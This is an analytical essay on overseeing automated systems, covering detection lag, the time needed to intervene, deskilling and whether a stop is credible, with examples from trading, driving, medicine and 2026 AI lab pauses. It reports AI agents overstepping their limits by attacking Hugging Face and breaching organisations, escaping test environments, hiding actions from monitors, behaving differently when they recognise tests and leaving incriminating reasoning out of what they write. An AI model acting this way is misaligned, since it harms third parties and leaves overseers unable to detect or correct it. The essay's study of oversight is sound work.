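The *detection lag* is the time between a harmful departure and the overseer's learning of it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, dates the attack to 11 July. Willison (2026) sets out what followed in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April.

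| Incident | Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | The agents attack | |
| | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible | 5 days |
| | 19 July | OpenAI starts investigating its agents' activity inside its own systems | 8 days |
| | 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents attacked Hugging Face | 9 days |
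| Anthropic's tests | April | The earliest of the misconfigured tests | |
| | 30 July | Anthropic discloses the breaches | 3 to 4 months |

The last figure is an upper limit on the detection lag, since Anthropic must have known before it told anyone. OpenAI's nine days are more certain. Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack before OpenAI did. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it on 16 July, OpenAI was still unaware of its own part. It found out four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in its internal investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

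OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company was judging its own product after the event, but if that conclusion is right, it had a monitor that could have noticed the behaviour and wasn't relying on it where the agents were running.

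*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing what agents produce can't reliably catch their errors, and that somebody has to supervise them as they work. The July incident supports this argument, since a reviewer wouldn't find an attack on another company in a test score. Such supervision is also the most demanding kind, because agents run all night.

### When a system recognises a test

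Planted errors test the official. Developers also test the system by giving it chances to misbehave. But a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test, much as a restaurant kitchen may be cleaner on the day of an inspection. Good behaviour in the test is then weak evidence of how the model behaves the rest of the time.

This especially weakens control by anticipation, where an agent behaves well because it expects correction. Suppose the official reads a random half of the decisions. If the system can't tell which ones she will read, each carries an even chance of correction, and a system that responds to correction has the same reason to get all of them right. If it can tell, it has a strong reason to behave well on the decisions she will read and no reason to on the others. Everything she reads will then be in order, even if the other decisions are not.

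The same uncertainty can help the overseer when she creates it. If a system can't distinguish real work from a test, it has to treat real work as a possible test. This is a reason to prefer tests built from real past cases, and checks at irregular times, to elaborate staged temptations. The uncertainty gets harder to create as systems become better at telling tests from real work.

Many systems write out their reasoning before they act, which can let a person or a monitor spot a problem without having to catch the system in the act. This check has become less dependable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that the explanations a model generates may not match the process that produced its answer. If developers penalise a system for what it writes, it may also learn to leave out the incriminating parts, so that the threat of correction improves the written record but not the system's conduct.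 OpenAI's plans after the July attack include more monitoring of written reasoning. That reasoning is still worth reading because an admission in it is useful evidence, though the lack of one proves little.

### Watching that is good enough

Someone who reads or clicks to approve a long run of mostly correct results isn't watching in the way virtual control requires. She may well miss more than half of the errors that look like ordinary work, and she won't know that she missed them.

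An overseer who seldom acts can notice errors in individual decisions if a monitor selects cases for her in which real errors are common, she knows the work well enough to judge them, and she has a source of information that the system didn't write, such as the claimant's own documents. The benefit office could keep her in practice by having her decide a few claims a day before seeing the system's answer. It should also plant errors among the other claims and tell her how she did.

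Finding faults in the system as a whole requires someone who looks at totals. The hotline's workers couldn't see the miscalculation from their desks, but a monthly count of overrides at each score might have shown that they kept rejecting the same kind. An analyst who compares refusal rates across months and cities doesn't need to be very vigilant, because a pattern stays in the figures until she looks, but she will miss a single disastrous decision.

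The people affected are often the quickest to notice a problem, as Hugging Face was. A family that has lost its housing benefit knows the same day that something has happened, and its attention doesn't fade. An office that makes complaints easy and has somebody read them gets thousands of watchers for very little money. These people will report wrongful refusals but rarely wrongful payments, and a person whom the system has deceived may never complain at all.

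## Whether the overseer can still correct or stop the system in time

If a family complains the day its housing benefit stops, the official may learn of the mistake within hours. But she can correct it only if she has a way to stop the system or amend its results, the skill to use it, and enough time. Together these make up her capacity to intervene, which is *a* in the earlier formula. If she notices every error but half of them too late to correct, *a* can't exceed 0.5, regardless of her formal authority.

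### How much time she has

The clock starts when the system goes wrong. Let *d* be the detection lag, *c* the time the overseer takes to work out what is happening and choose a response, *x* the time the response takes, and *h* the time until the harm becomes permanent. She is in time only if

*d* + *c* + *x* < *h*.

Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses a mortgage. The applicant complains after a week, a loan officer spends two weeks reviewing the file, and the bank takes a day to issue the offer. If the seller of the house will wait six weeks, the bank has nearly three weeks to spare. If the applicant doesn't complain and the bank finds the error only in its yearly audit, the house will probably have been sold to someone else.

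A driver has far less time. In the Tempe crash, the car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Hard braking on a dry road stops a car travelling at 39 miles an hour in roughly 22 metres, a distance it would otherwise cover in about 1.2 seconds. To stop in time, the operator therefore had to start braking within about 4.4 seconds of the detection. If she needed 1.5 seconds to react, she had to notice the pedestrian within 2.9 seconds, which is easy for someone watching the road but unlikely if they are looking at a phone.

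A trading fault has no single deadline, because the losses mount for as long as it lasts. If the fault costs a firm *r* a minute and the firm can bear a loss of *M*, then *h* is *M*/*r*. At $10 million a minute, a firm that can survive losing $50 million has five minutes to notice, understand and stop the fault.

An overseer who can't act faster can sometimes delay the point at which harm becomes permanent. The bank's slow review was acceptable only because a refusal is easy to reverse. A benefit office could keep paying a family until it had decided their appeal, so that they wouldn't lose their home because an official was slow. Software that moves files to a bin instead of deleting them gives its user days to notice a mistake. These measures have drawbacks, since the office will also pay some people who turn out not to qualify. But unlike a stop button, they protect people even when the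 detection lag is long. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so even an instant stop switch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

Nobody can postpone a collision in this way, but a car can drive more slowly. If the Tempe car had been going half as fast, its operator would have had twice as long to react over the same distance, and the car would have needed only a quarter of the distance to stop.

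### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that took it 45 minutes to stop. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

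Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still held a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, without retesting, so Power Peg no longer stopped when it had filled an order. After the market opened, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

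Senior staff noticed the problem quickly because they saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it, so the system kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. In the time condition, *d* was short and *c* took up most of the 45 minutes.

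Knight could have had much longer to act. Its system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", starting at about 8:01 that morning, and trading didn't open until 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly, they passed $2 million in under a second, too fast for a person watching a screen to act on the limit, but not for a program. Knight already used such a program elsewhere to shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups when their results went past set limits.

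The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013), slightly more than the fault had cost it each minute.

### A rule that acts first

US exchanges automatically halt trading across the whole stock market when prices fall far enough. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A second halt follows at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent trading ends for the day. The exchanges introduced these market-wide halts after the 1987 crash. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, they had used them on only one day, in 1997. The 7 per cent rule then stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020.

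Nobody had to decide on those days whether the fall was bad enough to halt trading, or persuade a colleague to agree. The halts did not stop prices from falling, and on 16 March the index ended the day about 12 per cent down. Nobody can know what would have happened that day without a halt. The rule succeeded in a narrower sense, because it took effect on time and gave people 15 minutes to think.

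The comparison with Knight isn't exact, because a market-wide halt depends on one number, whereas Knight had to tell a faulty program from a busy one. But Knight's staff, unlike the exchanges, hadn't decided in advance what would trigger a stop, and had to do so while the firm was losing about $10 million a minute.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants. People can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. When a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. Bainbridge thought engineers shouldn't build a plant if they can't build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

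### Whether a preset rule is still the overseer's control

When a rule intervenes before any person can, it is unclear whether the people who wrote it are still in control or only were in the past. Pettit has considered a similar question about citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. Voters can't reward or punish the members, but he argues that the people still have a form of control because they set the assembly up expecting it to reflect what they want.

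One objection is that the people control only the arrangement. Once the assembly is sitting, they have no further influence on what it decides. Setting it up made decisions they like more probable than if the richest person in the country decided, but that gives them control over how such matters are settled in general, not over this assembly's particular decision.

The same is true of a trading halt. On 9 March 2020, the people who had written the rule could no longer use it to influence the outcome, because it already fixed what would happen if the market fell 7 per cent. They had control over how the market responds to sharp falls because the rule was predictable. In this respect a simple rule is better than an assembly for the people who set it up, since they can say exactly what it will do.

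How much control people keep through a rule depends on whether they review it between uses. A rule that nobody revisits is like the posts beside Pettit's ball. In May 2010, share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour without setting off a market-wide trading halt, and regulators later lowered the first threshold for a halt from 10 to 7 per cent. People who watch how a rule performs and are ready to change it have virtual control over the process, though over months rather than seconds. If they stop reviewing it, the market is under the control of whoever wrote the rule, who may no longer be a regulator.

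Preset rules also catch only the problems that the people who wrote them thought of. Knight's router had a rule that blocked orders priced more than 9.5 per cent away from the market, but it didn't cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 orders. Even for other orders, it wouldn't have stopped a flood of trades at ordinary prices. Someone has to know how to deal with failures that the rules don't cover.

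### The practice that automation takes away

Bainbridge noticed that engineers often automate a job because they think people do it unreliably. They then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest, and expect those same people, now out of practice, to take over when the machine fails.

In the studies that Bainbridge reviewed, an experienced plant operator could bring a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshot and overcorrected, so the process swung back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent a year watching the controls may handle them like a beginner. She will take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. She may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction.

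Knowledge also fades when people don't use it, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that their successors would never have done so. The housing benefit office will have the same problem when the last caseworker who decided claims by hand retires.

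Skill also affects whether an overseer can intervene in time. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once must either act on very little information or spend time finding out what the process is doing. Automatic control can also use up the available time by compensating for a growing fault, which hides it until it is beyond control. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

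### What happened to the doctors

Researchers can use colonoscopy to measure whether people lose skill when they work with AI. A doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI help. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than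 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the effect. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and less focused without it.

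The study can't show that the AI caused the fall, because the doctors weren't randomly assigned to AI exposure and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and their colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI whose reaction Science Media Centre España (2025) published, thought that this extra work might explain the result. In the examinations that did use AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent, which is also lower than before, although the difference could be due to chance. This supports his explanation, because a heavier workload could reduce detection with and without AI, whereas lost skill doesn't so easily explain a low rate when the AI was helping.

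The fall may also matter less for patients than it seems, because the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

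| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after they lost access to the AI as they had before they got it. A small lasting loss is still possible, but one as large as the Polish study's main estimate is unlikely. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their rate afterward was also higher than their rate before it, but that difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

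Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A loss of skill might therefore disappear once people are working unaided again. The Polish conditions are more relevant to oversight, because an overseer will have been relying on the system until it fails and won't have a few months of unaided practice before she has to take over.

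However, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre under similar conditions, with AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. They found no decline in detection in the rooms without AI. Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may have improved with experience over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

The evidence that AI erodes this skill is weak, at least for doctors who still steer the camera and search the bowel themselves in every examination, even when the AI is on. The benefit official has stopped deciding claims, so she stands to lose more skill than they do, and none of these studies measured anyone in her position. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of US veterans' hospitals in which detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent after they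 introduced AI. But an accompanying editorial warned that trainees might come to depend on the AI, which would hide their lack of skill until somebody took the AI away.

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or to give them a simulator if that wasn't possible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, but operators can still practise general ways of tackling unfamiliar problems. The less often a system needs help, the more of this practice its overseers need, so the most successful systems may require the most spending on training.

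### Stopping is not correcting

An overseer with only an off switch must accept what the system produces or lose the service. An editor can rewrite a paragraph she dislikes, but if she could only cancel the whole issue, she would rightly let many bad paragraphs through.

Suppose a benefit system that works as the city intended is worth 100 to the city, and having no system is worth 0. The firm that runs it can save money by letting its quality slip. An official who can only switch the system off has no reason to do so while it is worth 90, 50 or even 10, since any of these is better than 0. If the firm realises this, it can let the quality fall until the system is worth almost 0. An official who can amend the results and the rules can bring the system back to 100 from any of these points.

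Now suppose the city keeps a simpler system in reserve that is worth 60. The official still has only an off switch, but she has a reason to use it whenever the main system is worth less than 60. The firm must hold its system above that level to keep the contract. The fallback therefore increases her control even in years when nobody uses it.

Stopping a system also doesn't undo the harm it has already done. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to trade, and its loss came from those positions. If the benefit system has been refusing valid claims for a month, somebody still has to find the affected families and reverse the decisions after switching it off. That requires records of each decision and the information it was based on.

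Stopping a system can itself be dangerous. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight, which has to be stabilised because nobody can just turn it off. Similarly, a driverless car shouldn't cut its engine in the fast lane of a motorway. Its designers have to build in, in advance, a way for it to get to the side of the road.

### Preparing to intervene

People are a good fallback only if there are enough of them. If the city had caseworkers decide one benefit claim in a hundred by hand, and each claim took half an hour, it would need seven caseworkers. They would stay in practice, and the official could compare their decisions with the system's. But if the system stopped, those seven could decide only 100 of the day's 10,000 claims. Together with the seven officials who already handle doubtful cases, they could decide 200. The city would need a rule for choosing the most urgent claims and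 another fallback, such as last month's version of the software, for the rest.

Going back to an earlier version, called *rollback*, is often the quickest correction. Knight's attempt failed because the technicians removed the new code without realising that the old code underneath was causing the trouble. A rollback is safe only if the people doing it know what state they are returning to and have checked that it still works. For example, a bank that has changed its lending rules since the earlier version can't assume that the earlier software will apply the new rules.

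Staged release limits the damage a fault does before anyone notices it. Suppose an update to the benefit system wrongly refuses one claim in twenty, and the office takes ten days to find out. The update produces 5,000 wrongful refusals in that time if it handles all 10,000 daily claims, but only 50 if the office first tries it on one claim in a hundred. The fault may take longer to show up among so few cases, but even after thirty days there would be only 150 wrongful refusals.

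Knight released its code in stages, a few servers at a time over several days. But the new exchange programme it was written for didn't start until 1 August, so the earlier stages gave little warning of what would happen when the programme's orders arrived. Knight also didn't check that all eight servers had the same software. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a second person to check could have prevented the episode. Stages help only if each one exposes the system to the conditions it will meet later, and somebody looks at the results before the next one begins.

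The only way to learn how long a shutdown takes is to carry one out. The benefit office could switch to its fallback one morning every few months and time each step. It might find that the person with the password is on holiday, or that the stop button halts new decisions but leaves the overnight payment run going. The measured times would show whether *c* and *x* fit within *h*, and officials would also practise the unfamiliar part of their job.

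Rehearsals can also cause harm. Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend in October 2011. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. In response, it changed that system and added the test data to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake, and ten months later one of them did.

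## Whether the overseer would intervene when it is costly

An official who has noticed a fault and has a working stop button may still decide not to press it. Suppose the firm behind the housing benefit system has quietly tightened a rule, and she can undo the change only by halting payments to thousands of families just before Christmas. If the firm expects her to put up with the new rule, her authority won't deter it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that when carrying out a threat would also hurt the person who made it, the threat works only if the other side believes it would be carried out. A country that threatened nuclear war over a minor border violation would probably not be believed, however many missiles it had.

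*Credible intervention* is intervention that the overseer would carry out if the occasion arose, despite its cost. It depends on her willingness to act, *w* in the earlier formula.

### The price of stopping

Let *K* be the cost of stopping the system, *L* the harm she fears and *p* the probability of that harm. If stopping would prevent the harm and she weighs nothing else, she stops when *pL* is greater than *K*, which means when

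*p* > *K*/*L*.

With *K* = 10 and *L* = 100, she stops the system once the harm is more than 10 per cent likely. If the city comes to depend on the system and *K* triples to 30, she waits until the harm is more than 30 per cent likely.

Suppose she gets twenty warnings in a year. Ten carry a 5 per cent chance of harm, six carry 15 per cent, three carry 25 per cent, and one carries 50 per cent. When stopping costs 10, she acts on the ten warnings above 5 per cent. When it costs 30, she acts only on the one at 50 per cent, although her legal powers and standards have not changed.

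She may be right not to stop. If stopping really costs 30, it would be foolish to stop just to avoid a 15 per cent chance of losing 100. The time to object was earlier, when the city was letting the cost rise.

The result also depends on who bears the losses. If the harm of 100 would fall almost entirely on claimants, and the official would bear only 10 of it, through blame, then a personal loss of 10 from stopping the system is enough to keep her from ever doing so. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, because a halt would lose them sales, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

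Competition also raises the threshold. Suppose a rival has a three-in-four chance of causing the same harm anyway. Stopping then prevents only 25 of the expected 100, so if stopping costs the company 10, it should stop only when the harm is more than 40 per cent likely.

### How reliance empties a power

A city can make its benefit system very disruptive to stop without anyone deciding to. It closes the old claims office, landlords start to count on same-day answers, and the school meals service begins using the system's records to decide which children qualify. The official who oversees the system still has the legal right to halt it. But once stopping it would do as much harm as she fears from letting it run, she has no reason to stop it even if she is certain of that harm, and her reserve power no longer has any effect.

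A firm can avoid being stopped by making itself indispensable, without interfering with the stop button. Clark lists this as one of the strategies an AI system could use to avoid a veto.

Schelling described a related problem, *salami tactics*, in which someone takes what they want in slices too thin to be worth fighting over. If each tightened rule costs claimants 5 and a halt costs 10, the official will never halt the system over a single rule, and after ten such changes claimants will have lost 50. She can avoid this by judging the changes together and deciding in advance how much total loss she will accept.

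### Making intervention credible

The most direct remedy is to lower the cost of stopping. A fallback that the city has tested might bring that cost back down from 30 to 10, which would also lower the threshold.

Partial measures help even if a full stop remains expensive. Suppose the official can send the most doubtful kinds of claim to caseworkers while the system handles the rest. If this costs 2 and prevents half the harm, it is worth doing once the harm is more than 4 per cent likely. A full stop that costs 30 is the better choice only above 56 per cent, but she can now respond to a 25 per cent risk with the partial measure instead of doing nothing. Toyota's assembly lines have long worked on this principle. A worker who pulls the cord beside the line summons a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station.

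An overseer can also commit herself in advance. She might, for example, stand to lose 20, in fines or reputation, if she fails to stop when a published standard requires it. A stop that costs 30 is then only 10 worse for her than doing nothing, so the threshold falls back to 10 per cent. The commitment has to be hard to escape, which is why the man who wants to drink less gives his key to a friend instead of making a promise to himself. It also needs a trigger that people can easily recognise, such as the 7 per cent fall in an index that halts stock market trading.

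The person who stops the system also needs protection from reprisals. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people, although everyone on board had formal authority to stop unsafe work. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46 per cent of crew members thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. The crew had also misread a pressure test, so fear wasn't the whole explanation.

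People may not use their power to intervene, even when doing so has only small drawbacks and they are protected from punishment. When an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up as it nears the runway, airline rules generally require the pilots to break off the landing and try again. This uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, and many airlines promise not to punish pilots for it. Yet a 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation, which promotes aviation safety, found that crews broke off only about 3 per cent of these unstable approaches. In a million approaches, roughly 35,000 would be unstable, and pilots would break off about 1,000 of them. The foundation also estimated that breaking off the landing could have prevented 83 per cent of the cases over 16 years in which aircraft ran off the runway.

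Nearly every unstable approach ends in a safe landing, so pilots learn that they can ignore the rule requiring them to abort one. If an overseer consistently stopped things when the rules required it, both she and the people she oversees would learn that the rules can't be ignored. Like the foundation, the city could therefore compare how often its official intervenes with how often its own criteria require her to.

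### The promise Anthropic took back

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic publicly committed in 2023 to pause developing and deploying more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk.) Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

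Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This alludes to Ulysses, whose sailors tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. His plan worked because the sailors refused to untie him when he begged. Anthropic had nobody in the sailors' position, since it had written its safety policy itself and could rewrite it.

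Anthropic's reasons for the change show how such a commitment can fail. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly hadn't happened. It also thought one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

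Anthropic's main argument, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Stopping would then prevent none of the harm, or add to it, so no probability would be high enough to meet the threshold. This is a serious argument, but a company will nearly always have rivals, so if the argument is right, the original pledge could bind only in circumstances that were never likely to arise. Anthropic did keep some commitments that apply when it is confident that other developers are doing the same.

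The old policy had some effect while it was not too hard to keep. Anthropic says it led the company to build stronger safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. It gave up the pledge before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be much harder. Based on the *K*/*L* threshold, one would expect this of a promise that only the promiser enforces.

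### What the companies stopped in 2026

Within six months of Anthropic's revision, both companies were stopping work, though no pledge required them to. *Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Reinforcement learning* comes later and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

| Company and date | What prompted the stop | What stopped | How long it lasted |
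|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' escape from a test environment and attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the large run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
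| OpenAI, September | A research model's limited access to the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions | The model's release, planned for October | Permanently, though a successor came out in November |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

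Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work in August. The dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and from Axios. Anthropic described its August pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

During its 11-day training pause in September, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its closed research environments, and they reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. From then on, it also barred its frontier models from the internet during training.

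Outsiders had less opportunity to judge whether the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, which assess the dangers of AI systems, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told both groups it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

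GPT-6.1 Astra differs because OpenAI withheld it before any customer could use it. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The company acted on employees' objections to a flagship product even though they came shortly before its launch.

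No regulator ordered any of these stops. The people who could insist on them were the companies' own executives and directors, who also had to answer for any lost sales.

### From October to December

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI had therefore lost some time by withholding GPT-6.1, but it hadn't given up on a more capable product.

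On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. He wrote that it wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. More than 100 technical employees are moving to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent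 commitments.

The delay may achieve less than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, he estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. All these figures depend on a speculative forecast of AI progress, but they show that a company can stop something large and visible without slowing down much.

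The delay is also hard to verify. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. But the post also mentions that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus. Even this critic believes that something in the schedule moved, and a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk.

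The prospectus also shows how much a longer stop could cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of these agreements. Spread evenly, the payments would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year. They make it much harder for Anthropic to do without revenue, though they aren't strictly a cost of stopping, since it owes most of the money whether or not it stops.

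Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. Withdrawing all its products for six weeks would cost it nearly $8 billion in sales, whereas postponing a training run would not reduce those sales. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, enough to survive six weeks without revenue but not several years. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth than expected could strain its finances, because its income depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed. Anthropic has come to depend on continuing to sell its products, much as the city depends on its benefit system.

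Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would still stop if they had to. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that if Anthropic came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". On the same day, OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every leading developer to make the same commitment. According to techtrenches.dev, OpenAI's statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

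Schelling would have found these promises weak, because nobody could tell when either company had broken one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to recognise when safe development has become impossible, or why he would then stop. A promise would be more convincing if it named the test results that would lead to a halt and the outsiders who would judge them.

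### What the pauses are evidence of

On a favourable reading, these pauses show a real willingness to intervene. Two fierce competitors repeatedly stopped valuable work without being ordered to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model then available, so OpenAI accepted a disadvantage. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said that the company had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so.

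Sceptics reply that the companies acted only after harm was done. That is true of the pauses in August and of OpenAI's pause in September, if a breach of containment counts as harm. But an overseer on standby is supposed to act after something goes wrong, and stopping after a small disaster is better than stopping after a large one. It is more damaging that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The shelving of GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's two delays fit the sceptics' account less well, since none was a response to harm by the model in question.

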